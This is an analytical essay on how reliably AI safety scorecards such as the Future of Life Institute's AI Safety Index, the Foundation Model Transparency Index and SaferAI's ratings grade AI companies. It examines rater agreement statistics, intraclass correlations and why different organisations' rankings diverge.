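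Severity cancels out of a ranking only if the same people grade every company. Suppose Rater B grades Company 2 and Rater C grades Company 3. Company 2 gets 2.0 and Company 3 gets 2.5, although any rater who graded both would rank Company 2 higher. Ten Hove and colleagues show that in such designs, part of the variance in severity counts as error even for rankings. That part grows as the companies share fewer raters, and when they share none, consistency and absolute agreement are the same.

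The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers grading scales based on absolute standards rather than relative rankings, so a company's letter grade should not depend on how other companies did. Rater B gives the best of the five invented companies a C+ and fails two, while Rater C gives the best company a B+ and fails none. A headline saying that no company did better than a C+ would therefore be true or false depending on the rater, even though consistency is perfect. For letter grades, the relevant form of the intraclass correlation is absolute agreement. Written standards should bring raters' severity closer together, but one has to measure whether they have.

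Comparing grades between editions also requires absolute agreement if the panel changes. The July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index shows arrows for companies whose grade has changed since the winter. The arrows for OpenAI and Meta each depend on 0.02 of a grade point. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.30. Meta rose from a D to a D+ with a score of 1.32, and a D+ starts at 1.30.

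The Institute says that the panel stayed largely the same, with one new member. If seven people grade a domain and the new member is half a point harsher than the other six, the average is 0.07 lower than it would be if the new member were as harsh as the rest. That is more than three times the margin behind either arrow, and the effect would be larger in a domain with fewer graders. The new member may well grade like the others, but readers can't check this because they can't see individual grades. The edition also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, which could have moved the grades too.

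Comparisons between domains have the same problem. The Institute calls existential safety the industry's weakest domain, and no company got more than a D+ there. But not every reviewer graded every domain. If the reviewers who graded existential safety are stricter than those who graded information sharing, some of the difference in grades comes from their strictness. With grades this low, the Institute's conclusion is probably right, but high consistency within each domain would not support it, because consistency ignores differences in how strict reviewers are.

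### Would another panel do the same?

Statisticians call raters "random" if they represent a larger population of raters, and "fixed" if they are the only raters of interest. Shrout and Fleiss paired random raters with absolute agreement and fixed raters with consistency, and many later writers have treated the two choices as one. McGraw and Wong separated them by adding consistency for random raters and absolute agreement for fixed raters.

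Koo and Li point out that, for a given definition of agreement, the ICC formulas for random and fixed raters are identical when the same raters score every subject. But an ICC for fixed raters applies only to the raters in the study, while one for random raters can be generalized to similar raters.

Shrout and Fleiss thought it appropriate to treat raters as fixed when the same judges do all the rating and the researcher only wants to know how much noise in their average rating will weaken its correlation with another variable. Ten Hove and colleagues argue that raters should seldom, if ever, be treated as fixed, because they are nearly always a sample of the people who could have done the rating. If they were the whole population, it would be unclear what the ICC generalises to. Ten Hove and colleagues apply this even to the US Supreme Court, because its membership changes and other candidates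 exist.

Ten Hove and colleagues have the better case for published safety grades, because the AI Safety Index's panel has already changed and a company or regulator wants to know whether other competent experts would have given similar grades. However, the reviewers aren't a random sample, even if the formula treats them as one. The Institute selected its seven reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and people who accept such an invitation may be more worried about AI, or more alike in their views, than experts in general. An ICC from their grades therefore applies at best to panels recruited in a similar way.

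### One reviewer or the average of seven

The average of a panel is more reliable than a single member's grade. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters from the reliability r of one:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Averaging the grades of k raters divides the error variance by k and leaves the variance between companies unchanged. If one rater's reliability is 0.5, the two variances are equal. With seven raters, the error variance falls to a seventh of the variance between companies, and the reliability of the average is 1 / (1 + 1/7), or 0.875.

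Agreement between reviewers in other fields is often below 0.5. *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies of journal peer review that found a mean ICC of 0.34. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) reports that correlations between grant reviewers often fall between 0.2 and 0.4. Experts who grade AI companies may agree more or less than this, but the formula shows what values like these would mean for a panel.

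| Reliability of one rater | Average of two | Average of three | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.875 |

A panel of seven can thus produce a fairly reliable average even if its members agree rather poorly. This is a good reason to have a panel, but readers can easily mistake the reliability of the average for that of a single rater. Shrout and Fleiss describe a 1972 study of interpersonal warmth in which 30 observers rated 15 people. The researcher correctly reported a reliability of 0.90 for the average of the 30, but then drew conclusions about single observers, whose reliability was below 0.30. Someone who reads that a safety index has a reliability of 0.9 could likewise expect any one expert to give about the same grade as the panel. Shrout and Fleiss advise reporting both figures in such cases.

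The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If seven reviewers all rely on the same mistaken claim in their evidence, averaging their grades doesn't remove the error, and the ICC counts it as a real difference between companies. Raters who discuss their scores before submitting them also break the assumption. Ten Hove and colleagues therefore say that an ICC calculated from scores that raters have already calibrated with each other doesn't measure reliability. Organisers need the first-round scores to measure it.

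### Dropping the weakest companies

Suppose the organisers of the invented panel remove Companies 4 and 5, perhaps because neither has published a safety framework. The three raters give the remaining companies the same grades as before, and the variance in their severity is still 0.25. But Rater A's remaining grades are 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0, so the variance between companies falls from 1.075 to 0.25. Absolute agreement for one rater falls from 0.81 to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.50. For the average of the three raters, it falls from 0.93 to 0.75.

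Statisticians call this range restriction, and it also affects grant review. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) presents software that demonstrates it with grant proposals. When only proposals of similar quality are included, the estimated reliability is often zero, even if it is adequate across all the proposals.

When two schemes score different companies, a higher ICC therefore doesn't show that one has better raters. Totals in the 2025 Transparency Index spanned 81 points, while SaferAI's spanned 26. If the raters in both schemes made errors of the same size in points, the Transparency Index would have a much higher ICC. An organiser could also raise a scheme's ICC by adding a few companies that publish almost nothing about safety, without improving the rubric or training the raters.

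A high ICC for all the companies doesn't show that raters can tell the leading ones apart. The nine overall scores in the July 2026 Safety Index have a variance of 0.72, but the top three (Anthropic with 2.66, OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01) have a variance of only 0.11. Suppose, for illustration, that each of seven reviewers scores a company with an independent error whose standard deviation is about 0.6 grade points. The error variance of their average would be 0.36 / 7, or 0.05. Reliability would then be about 0.93 for all nine companies but only 0.52 for the top three. The difference between two companies' averages would have a standard error of 0.32, while the gaps between neighbours in the top three are 0.38 and 0.27. The panel would easily separate Anthropic from Mistral, last with 0.33, but another panel might well rank the top three differently.

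One way around the problem is to report the error in grade points. In the invented panel, the standard deviation of the raters' severity is 0.5 with or without the two weakest companies. Ten Hove and colleagues suggest that this kind of standard error may be more informative than an ICC when readers care about absolute scores. They also ask researchers to publish the separate variances, which lets readers calculate the form of ICC they need and see whether a low ICC comes from careless raters or from similar companies.

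### How little ten companies can show

An ICC from a small sample is very uncertain. Shrout and Fleiss give formulas for confidence intervals, which assume that companies' true scores and raters' errors are normally distributed. If one rater's consistency comes out at 0.70, the 95% intervals are roughly these:

| Companies | Raters | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.37 to 0.91 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.48 to 0.89 |
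| 30 | 3 | 0.53 to 0.83 |

Koo and Li call an ICC poor below 0.5, moderate up to 0.75, good up to 0.9 and excellent above that. They apply these labels to the whole confidence interval rather than to the estimate. By that rule, the consistency of three raters who scored ten companies is somewhere between poor and excellent. More than doubling the number of raters narrows the interval less than tripling the number of companies. Koo and Li recommend at least 30 varied subjects and at least three raters, but METR's 2025 list has only twelve companies with a published safety framework, so a panel that scored each company once could not have reached 30 subjects.

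Absolute agreement is even harder to estimate because it also depends on how much severity varies among possible raters, and three raters are a tiny sample. In the example with ten companies and three raters, if half of the error came from severity, an absolute agreement of 0.70 would have an interval of about 0.26 to 0.91. In the invented panel, which has three raters and five companies, the interval around 0.81 runs from about 0.10 to 0.98. The raters in that panel never depart from their half-point pattern, so all of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how harsh or lenient other raters would be and how much other companies would differ.

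## How much agreement have published schemes shown?

Two projects that score AI developers have published how often their raters agreed before discussing their scores. In the three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, two researchers gave the same score to 85% to 89% of company-criterion pairs. In the study of the White House commitments, two researchers agreed on 76%. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute describe their scoring in some detail but don't give a comparable figure. The published figures mostly cover only the scoring step, because the raters worked largely from evidence their team had already collected.

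### Three editions of the Transparency Index

In each edition of the index, two members of the research team separately decided whether each company had disclosed the information required for each of the 100 indicators. When they disagreed, they discussed the disagreement and settled on a score. In 2023 they initially disagreed on 148 of 1,000 company-indicator pairs, an agreement rate of 85.2%.

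*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports that answered each one. For the first edition, the team had itself searched for public information, which often bears on an indicator only indirectly and so makes scoring more subjective. The team expected direct answers to reduce this problem, but agreement barely changed. The two researchers disagreed on 206 of 1,400 pairs (85.3% agreement), or about 15 per company, the same as in 2023.

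The direct answers may have helped more than this suggests. Companies' average score was much closer to 50 in 2024, so the raters were less likely to agree by chance, which kappa corrects for. Bommasani and colleagues give no kappa for 2024 when they describe their scoring, but an estimate based on the average score is about 0.70, compared with the published 0.67 for 2023.

In 2025 the agreement rate rose to 89.4%, with 138 disagreements in 1,300 pairs, or between 10 and 11 per company. Wan and colleagues note that this is the highest rate of any edition, but they don't report a kappa for it. Companies averaged about 31 points before they responded to their draft scores, which implies a kappa of about 0.75. Both estimates assume that the two raters awarded points at roughly the same rate.

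The indicators also changed substantially in 2025, so the rise in agreement may not mean that the team got better at scoring. Only nine of the 100 indicators carried over unchanged, and 55 were new. The team made several indicators more precise. The old indicator on capabilities gave companies a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. The new one requires a list of the capabilities that the company specifically optimised during post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training. Companies must also release their code and prompts before an evaluation counts as reproducible, which leaves raters less to interpret. Other changes may have reduced agreement. For instance, a company can now earn a point by explaining that it lacks a figure and naming the supplier that has it, and two raters could disagree about whether the explanation is clear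 enough.

The mix of companies changed too. IBM finished with 95 points, while Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. Midjourney and Mistral earned none of the 34 points for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources behind their models. Raters seldom disagree about a company that discloses nothing, so including such companies raises agreement. Kappa doesn't remove this effect because, like an intraclass correlation, it tends to rise when companies differ more widely.

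The rise could also be partly chance. The increase of four percentage points since 2024 would be about three times its standard error if all pairs were independent, but about 1.3 times if disagreements about the same company had a correlation of only 0.05 (an assumed figure). Chance could easily produce an increase of 1.3 standard errors. Agreement on the nine unchanged indicators would be a fairer comparison, but they account for only 117 pairs in 2025, too few to detect a change of this size.

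All the raters belonged to the team that wrote the indicators. They probably share an understanding of the indicators that goes beyond the written definitions, so outsiders using the same rubric might agree less often. Bommasani and colleagues suggested in 2024 that future editions could use scorers from outside the research team to make the results more reproducible. The 2025 edition again used team members.

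### Two searches for the same evidence

The 2025 agreement rate measures agreement between two people who scored the same file of evidence. It doesn't show whether another team would have compiled the same file, but a comparison in the same paper provides some evidence on this.

Six companies did not submit reports, so Wan and colleagues searched for those companies' disclosures. They also had an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, search the same kinds of sources on its own. Team members then compared the results for each indicator. The agent had found more relevant information on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the human team on 8. The searches therefore differed on about 21 of 100 indicators, twice the number on which the two scorers disagreed.

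Most of the additional information the agent found was about how companies distribute their models and monitor their use, which is scattered over many web pages. The human team did better at finding information about the data and computing power behind a model, which usually requires a close reading of a few long documents.

Additional information doesn't always change a score, so the effect on scores must have been smaller than 21 points. The AI agent is also an imperfect substitute for a second human team, because it probably makes different mistakes. It returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, while the human team mostly missed things. Still, if two human teams differed even half as much, the choice of searchers could affect a company's score as much as the choice of scorers.

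Wan and colleagues merged the findings of both searches before the scoring, which was sensible because it gave the raters better evidence. It also made disagreements less likely when only one rater had overlooked a document. Overlooked information had been one of the main causes of disagreement in 2023. Merging the findings cannot correct an error that both searches made. For DeepSeek and Alibaba, a Chinese-speaking member of the team annotated the non-English documents. If that person misread a passage, both raters probably relied on the misreading and agreed on the wrong score.

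### What companies' replies changed

The index team sends every company its draft scores and lets it respond before publication. In 2023 companies had two weeks to object, and their rebuttals raised the average score by about one point. In 2024 the exchange took several weeks, with emails and video calls, and companies could earn points by publishing new information. Over the whole process, including the reports they submitted at the start, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score.

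In 2025, companies had one week to send a first reply, though many continued the discussion by email or in meetings. They clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and their final scores averaged 9.71 points higher than their draft scores. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points, and finished with 66. Without that gain it would have scored 47, one point above the top of the seven-company middle group, which scored between 26 and 46.

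Companies' replies changed scores about as much as settling the raters' disagreements could have. The raters disagreed on between 10 and 11 indicators per company, and settling a disagreement changes a rater's total by at most one point. The published agreement rate of 89.4% was calculated before the replies, so it applies to scores that the team later revised, in some cases heavily.

For an index of transparency, much of this revision is legitimate. A company that publishes its energy use in response to a draft score has become more transparent and should score higher. Companies can also point out mistakes that an outside rater could not notice. But they have good reason to contest points they were denied and little reason to report points they didn't deserve, so corrections will mostly raise scores. Corrections will also favour companies with staff available to write to the researchers.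 Wan and colleagues acknowledge that companies which engaged more scored considerably higher, and that scores depend a good deal on the effort companies put in.

### Vague wording in the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the Transparency Index, and two of them, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the index. Two authors separately scored all 480 company-criterion pairs and gave a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%. All the authors then discussed the other 117 pairs and agreed on the final scores.

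Wang and colleagues describe agreement on 76% of pairs as "substantial agreement", which seems generous. They don't give a kappa, but it can't have been higher than about 0.55. Raters who disagree on 24% of pairs can differ by at most 24 percentage points in how often they say yes, so they would agree on at least 47% of pairs by chance. On Landis and Koch's scale, that makes the agreement at most "moderate", since "substantial" begins at 0.61.

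The wording of the criteria probably explains at least part of the lower agreement. The index team wrote its own indicators, whereas Wang and colleagues used verbatim excerpts from the White House document. They identify two core sources of disagreement: the commitments, and how they apply to each company, are ambiguous, and some companies document their work in much more detail than others. The two projects also had different raters and partly different companies, which may also have contributed to the gap.

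Wang and colleagues added more specific criteria to the government's wording during scoring, where disagreements showed it was unclear. This makes the agreement rate harder to interpret. Some first scores may predate the final criteria, in which case two people using the finished rubric might agree more often. But the raters could also learn something from each revision about how the other had read the indicator, so they may have been less independent than two raters who had not worked together.

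The 117 disagreements average about seven per company, out of 30 indicators. OpenAI met 25 indicators, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22. If the group had settled one or two of its discussions differently, the order of the top four could have changed. The larger differences are much less sensitive to such decisions. Apple met only four indicators and would have finished last even with several more.

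### SaferAI's reviewed scores

In Stelling and colleagues' first round of scoring, one researcher scored the criteria on risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, and risk treatment, and another scored those on risk governance. Two more researchers then reviewed all 780 scores, checking that the reasoning was sound and that the team had treated companies consistently. The team repeated this review until disagreements were "minimal".

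Each pair therefore had only one first-round score, and seeing it may have influenced the reviewers. An agreement rate requires a second person to score the same pairs without knowing the first scores, and Stelling and colleagues don't describe such a step. "Minimal" is also vague, since the team could still have disagreed about five pairs or fifty, and by one level of the scale or three.

The review was probably still useful. A reviewer who reads twelve companies' scores on one criterion side by side can notice that two similar passages received 25% and 50%, which raters who work through one company at a time could easily miss. When a company updated its framework during the assessment, the team rescored the affected criteria and checked the other companies' scores again. But this kind of review is better at finding inconsistency than overall strictness, because the scores would look consistent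 if the first researcher was strict with every company.

The division of labour affects the ranking at the top, where Anthropic finished with 34% and OpenAI with 33%. OpenAI scored higher on risk identification and on risk analysis and evaluation, and only slightly lower on risk treatment, so it led across these three dimensions combined. Anthropic came first because of risk governance, where it received 49% and OpenAI 35%. If that gap had been about four percentage points smaller, the two would have tied. A single researcher produced the first governance scores, and nobody knows how far another researcher's would have differed.

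Rater error also affects one of the paper's main findings. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company which matched the highest score any company received on each criterion would score 51% overall, almost three times the median of 18%. Taking the highest score tends to select errors in companies' favour. Suppose that all twelve frameworks deserve 25% on some criterion, and that raters score one framework in ten a level too high. The chance that at least one of the twelve gets 50% is then about 72%, so the highest score on that criterion would usually be a mistake. The consistency review should have caught some of these mistakes, and they seem unlikely to explain most of the gap between 18% and 51%. But without an agreement figure, one can't estimate how much of it they explain.

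The same uncertainty affects comparisons over time. Stelling and colleagues keep their method fixed so that readers can track companies' progress. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. SaferAI most recently updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. If a company's score rises by two or three points after an update, the framework may have improved, or the raters may have read similar sentences a little more generously.

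SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and nothing in the scores suggests favouritism. It's still a good reason to want a second rater from outside SaferAI, since four colleagues might all understand what G42 meant by a sentence that an outsider would find vague.

SaferAI publishes every score, so outsiders could calculate the missing agreement rate themselves. They could rate some of the frameworks without looking at SaferAI's scores, then compare the two sets.

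### Averages without a spread

The Future of Life Institute sent its evidence to the seven reviewers of the AI Safety Index on 3 June 2026. Each reviewer graded the domains that matched their expertise. The Institute then averaged the grades, so reviewers didn't have to settle disagreements. Its description of the process doesn't mention any discussion between reviewers before they submitted their grades. If there was none, the Institute has the independent grades that an intraclass correlation requires.

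The Institute hasn't published these data, however. Readers see an average for each company in each domain, and in the July 2026 edition these averages appear only as letters. The Institute also doesn't state how many reviewers graded each domain. Outsiders therefore can't calculate an agreement rate or an intraclass correlation, see whether one reviewer was harsher than the rest, or put a margin of error on any grade.

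The report quotes reviewers anonymously, and their comments hint at how far they agreed. On risk assessment, two reviewers singled out OpenAI for covering the broadest range of risks, while another praised Anthropic's tests for deceptive behaviour. On governance, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others took into account that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. All three received an F, but an F covers every average below 0.7, so the reviewers may have been unanimous or a few of them may have given a D.

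The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), lets readers work out somewhat more. It printed numerical averages for each domain and stated that at least four of the seven reviewers had graded every domain. With so few graders, some averages reveal the individual grades. For example, xAI scored 0 for risk assessment, which is possible only if every reviewer gave it an F.

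The averages for safety frameworks show that reviewers disagreed about how to grade companies without one. Zhipu AI, xAI and Meta had not published a framework, and each scored 0.35 on a scale where an F counts as 0, a D− as 0.7 and a D as 1.0. If the reviewers gave ordinary letter grades, the only way for four to seven of them to average 0.35 is for half to give an F and half a D−. Perhaps some reviewers gave credit for the pledge to write a framework that all three companies had signed at the AI summit in Seoul, and others did not. The disagreement is small in grade points, but it concerns the basic question of what the grade is for, and the published F doesn't show it.

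The missing grades also make it hard to compare editions. Between 2024 and July 2026, OpenAI's overall score rose from 1.32 to 2.28 and Anthropic's from 2.13 to 2.66. Meanwhile, the Institute reduced the number of indicators from 42 to 37, and only four of the original seven reviewers were still on the panel. The Institute could easily check how much of the increase came from those four and how much from the three new members, but nobody else can. If the four also raised their grades, the companies probably did improve, at least by the evidence available to the panel. If most of the increase came from the new members, it may only reflect a more lenient panel.

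### Should individual grades stay confidential?

There are good reasons not to publish which reviewer gave which grade. AI companies fund research, give academics access to their models and hire their students. A professor who thinks a company deserves an F might reasonably fear the consequences of saying so publicly and give it a D instead. The Institute selects reviewers without conflicts of interest, which reduces this risk but can't rule out future dealings with the companies. Companies could also try to discredit the harshest reviewer instead of answering the criticism. Publicity may lower some grades too, since a reviewer who campaigns for stricter regulation may not want to be seen giving any company a B. Reviewers who could look up their colleagues' grades from the last edition might also give more similar grades in the next.

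The drawback is that readers have to trust the average. They can't tell whether the reviewers agreed on a C or were deeply split, and they can't find mistakes in the individual grades. The July 2026 report gives OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its table of results and as a C+ in the text beneath it, which a careful reader can spot because the number and both letters are on the same page. But no outsider could notice if someone at the Institute had mistyped a reviewer's grade before calculating an average.

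Confidentiality only requires the Institute to withhold reviewers' names, though. It could publish the number of graders and the standard deviation for each domain, or calculate an intraclass correlation itself. The Transparency Index reports an agreement rate without saying which researcher gave which score. Publishing all the grades under labels such as "Reviewer 1" would be more informative but riskier, because the panel is small and its members are well known. A reader who knows their views might guess who gave Anthropic a D. Summary figures are much less risky. In a domain with only four graders, a reviewer could sometimes use their own grade to narrow down the others, but the Institute could avoid that by pooling domains.

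The Institute already publishes anonymous quotes from individual reviewers, and they are often harsh. One reviewer called a company's mitigation plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". If publishing such remarks doesn't endanger candour, publishing a standard deviation of the reviewers' scores probably wouldn't either. Confidentiality is a good reason to omit reviewers' names, but not the spread of their scores.

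The table below compares the procedures and includes AI Lab Watch, whose scores came from one person. Agreement rates are for scores given before discussion.

| Scheme | Who scored | How they settled differences | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index 2023 | Two researchers, separately | Discussion between the two | 85.2% of 1,000 pairs | 0.67 |
| Transparency Index 2024, Bommasani and colleagues | Two researchers, separately | Discussion between the two | 85.3% of 1,400 pairs | About 0.70 (estimate) |
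| Transparency Index 2025, Wan and colleagues | Two researchers, separately | Discussion between the two | 89.4% of 1,300 pairs | About 0.75 (estimate) |
| White House commitments, Wang and colleagues | Two authors, separately | Discussion among all authors | 75.6% of 480 pairs | At most 0.54 (calculated) |
| SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues | One researcher per criterion, then two reviewers | Repeated review | None given | None given |
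| AI Safety Index 2026, Future of Life Institute | Seven experts, each in some or all domains | Averaging | None given | None given |
| AI Lab Watch | One person | No second rater | Not possible | Not possible |

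## Do different organisations' scores agree with each other?

If we treat each organisation as a single rater, the clearest disagreement is over whether Google DeepMind ranks above Meta. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in their scoring for SaferAI. They note that AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, and that the AI Safety Index also rates Google DeepMind higher. In the Index's July 2026 edition, Google DeepMind has 2.01 grade points and Meta has 1.32.

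SaferAI scores Meta one point above Google DeepMind, which is practically a tie. In its June 2025 ratings, the criterion on whether a framework covers the risks known from the literature carried 5% of the total weight, so raising a company from 25% to 50% on that criterion alone would add 1.25 points to its total. AI Lab Watch ranks the two companies in the opposite order, but this matters less than the difference in the size of the gaps. AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind four times Meta's score.

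### Is it only because SaferAI scores frameworks?

Stelling and colleagues attribute the divergence to their focus on explicit commitments in safety frameworks. The other two schemes also consider factors such as safety research and model cards. Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments on risk modelling (working out how a danger could lead to harm) and on monitoring after deployment. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which score lower under SaferAI's rubric.

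This fits what is known of AI Lab Watch. For planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities appear soon, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26% and Meta 0%. SaferAI gives no credit for plans published outside the company's framework. The two companies' overall AI Lab Watch scores differ by 15 points, so they must also differ in other categories unless planning has more than half of the total weight.

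The AI Safety Index allows a better test of SaferAI's explanation because one of its six domains covers only safety frameworks. If the explanation is right, the gap between the two companies should shrink or disappear in that domain.

| | SaferAI, June 2025 | Index, frameworks domain, summer 2025 | SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues | Index, frameworks domain, July 2026 | Index, overall, July 2026 |
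|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36% | 2.15 | 34% | B− | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 34% | 2.00 | 33% | C+ | 2.28 |
| Meta | 26% | 1.50 | 21% | C− | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 1.50 | 20% | C | 2.01 |
| xAI | 19% | 1.50 | 16% | D | 0.65 |

The gap disappeared in summer 2025, when Google DeepMind and Meta both got 1.50 for their frameworks, although the Future of Life Institute gave them 1.76 and 1.06 overall. This is the clearest comparison available between the Institute's reviewers and SaferAI, because both assessed the same versions of the same documents.

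Later editions support the explanation less well. In winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded Google DeepMind's framework a full letter above Meta's, at C+ and D+. In July 2026 the grades were C and C−. The underlying scores could differ by almost nothing or by nearly 0.6 grade points, so the gap may be smaller than the overall gap of 0.69, but Google DeepMind is still ahead. SaferAI's narrower scope probably explains a good part of the divergence, but reviewers who look only at frameworks don't consistently see a tie.

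The documents had also changed by then. The July 2026 grading sheets from the Future of Life Institute list a Google DeepMind framework and a second Meta framework, both dated April 2026, after SaferAI had finished its assessment. Such updates can change scores a lot. In June 2025 SaferAI gave Meta 90% and Google DeepMind 10% for having a policy to halt development when safeguards fall short. That criterion carried 3.25% of the total weight, so it accounted for 2.6 points of Meta's 4-point lead. The July 2026 reviewers found that Meta had since backslid on its commitments to pause. A rater who had scored Meta highly in 2025 would have good reason to give the newer text a lower score, even if they still agreed with the earlier one.

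### A rank correlation from five companies

SaferAI and the July 2026 Safety Index have five companies in common. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. With d as the difference between a company's two ranks and n as the number of companies, the formula is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

SaferAI ranks the five companies in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI. The Index has the same order but with Meta and Google DeepMind swapped. Those two companies' ranks each differ by one place and the others match, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. The frameworks domain in July 2026 gives the same correlation because its order for these five companies matches the overall order.

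Five companies can be ranked in only 120 ways, and 5 of those produce a correlation of 0.9 or more, so two unrelated rankings would agree this well about 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.9 is therefore reasonable evidence that the rankings are related, as most people would expect, but it leaves the strength of the relationship very uncertain. A standard approximation, which is unreliable with so few companies, gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.99.

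The correlation also depends on two small gaps in SaferAI's scores. It would be 1 if Google DeepMind had scored two more points, and 0.8 if OpenAI had scored two more points and overtaken Anthropic. The study of the White House commitments put OpenAI narrowly ahead of Anthropic, so the order of those two companies seems uncertain.

The assessments' different dates weaken the evidence further. The Index's reviewers read newer documents for three of the five companies, including Anthropic, which replaced its framework between the two assessments. Real changes at the companies may therefore explain some of the disagreement between the schemes. The schemes may also agree by coincidence in some cases, if a company improved but the second group of raters was stricter.

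### Three ways to disagree about a company

Investors have the same problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ESG ratings from six prominent agencies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. That average is lower than the 0.9 above, but the two figures aren't really comparable, since the ESG figure comes from hundreds of companies and the 0.9 from five.

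Berg and colleagues divide disagreement into three kinds. Scope divergence arises when one agency counts something that another leaves out, such as lobbying. Measurement divergence arises when agencies assess the same attribute differently, for example when one judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by court cases. Weight divergence arises when agencies disagree about how much each attribute should count.

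In an invented example, Scheme A gives a company 40% for mitigation and 20% for governance, weights them equally and reports 30%. Scheme B gives the same company 50% for mitigation, 20% for governance and 90% for safety research, weights them 60%, 20% and 20%, and reports 52%. Scheme B's result is 22 points higher because it rates mitigation higher, includes safety research and uses different weights.

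If Scheme B left out safety research and kept its other two weights in a ratio of three to one, its score would be 42.5%, so scope accounts for 9.5 points of the difference. Making those two weights equal would lower the score to 35%, so weights account for 7.5 points. The remaining 5 points come from measurement, because Scheme B scored mitigation ten points higher. This division depends somewhat on the order of the steps. If the mitigation scores are made equal before the weights, measurement accounts for 7.5 points and weights for 5.

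Berg and colleagues compared agencies that organise their ratings very differently. They sorted 709 indicators into 64 common categories and estimated statistically how much weight each agency gave each category. Differences in measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence between ratings, differences in scope for 38% and differences in weights for only 6%. They also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company seems to influence its scores in individual categories.

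These percentages may not hold for AI companies. AI safety schemes probably differ more in scope than ESG ratings do, since SaferAI reads one kind of document and the Safety Index covers everything from privacy to military contracts. But the rater effect could well occur here too. A reviewer who grades Anthropic in several domains of the Index may let a good impression from one domain affect the next. SaferAI has a different researcher produce the first governance scores, which should limit this effect a little.

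### Which kind are the AI cases?

AI Lab Watch's low score for Meta looks mostly like scope divergence, because the scorecard rewards activities that SaferAI doesn't consider. The Safety Index contains an even clearer case, because the same panel ranked companies differently on frameworks than it did overall. In July 2026 its reviewers gave xAI a D for its framework, slightly better than the D− they gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no framework. But xAI finished below both overall, partly because it got an F for current harms, where they each got a C−. Comparing a framework ranking with an overall ranking would therefore show a disagreement about xAI even if the same people had produced both.

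Weights can also change which company ranks higher when overall scores are close. Meta leads Google DeepMind on three of SaferAI's four equally weighted dimensions, but Google DeepMind leads on risk treatment, by 27% to 20%. If risk treatment counted for 35% and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would score slightly higher than Meta overall.

In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute attributed the differences between SaferAI's scores and its own panel's grades to the reviewers' weightings. This is possible, since one reviewer reported putting more emphasis on risk treatment and governance. But using SaferAI's scores from that June, Meta and Google DeepMind tie only if those two categories together count for about 80% of the total, assuming equal weights within that pair and among the remaining categories. SaferAI gives the pair 50%. The weightings may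 have contributed, but they seem unlikely to explain all of the differences unless most of the panel shared that reviewer's emphasis.

Coarse grading may also explain the disagreement. SaferAI's scores for the five companies ranged over 17 points and the panel's over 0.65 grade points, so Meta's four-point lead over Google DeepMind on SaferAI's scale corresponds to only about 0.15 of a grade point. If a few reviewers had rounded Meta down or Google DeepMind up, that would have been enough to remove the lead.

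Stelling and colleagues assess whether a framework describes the required processes, and say they don't assess how well those processes are designed. A company can therefore score well for defining capability thresholds even if it sets them too high to catch a dangerous model. The Institute's reviewers also grade frameworks on a different basis, which is confidence that they would prevent catastrophic risks, with a C for moderate confidence and a D for low confidence. A reviewer who considers the thresholds too high should lower the grade. This is measurement divergence as Berg and colleagues define it, since both organisations assess the same attribute by different standards.

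Watermarking is a similar case. The study of the White House commitments gave full marks even to companies with nothing to watermark. The Institute's reviewers in summer 2025 thought watermarking was still underdeveloped at most companies. Both groups could be right, because they applied different rules to different sets of companies.

Only measurement divergence can therefore be a failure of inter-rater reliability, and only the part of it that would remain if both organisations applied the same criterion and scoring rule. Scope and weight divergence don't depend on rater error. Two organisations whose raters never made a mistake would still disagree if one counted safety research and the other didn't.

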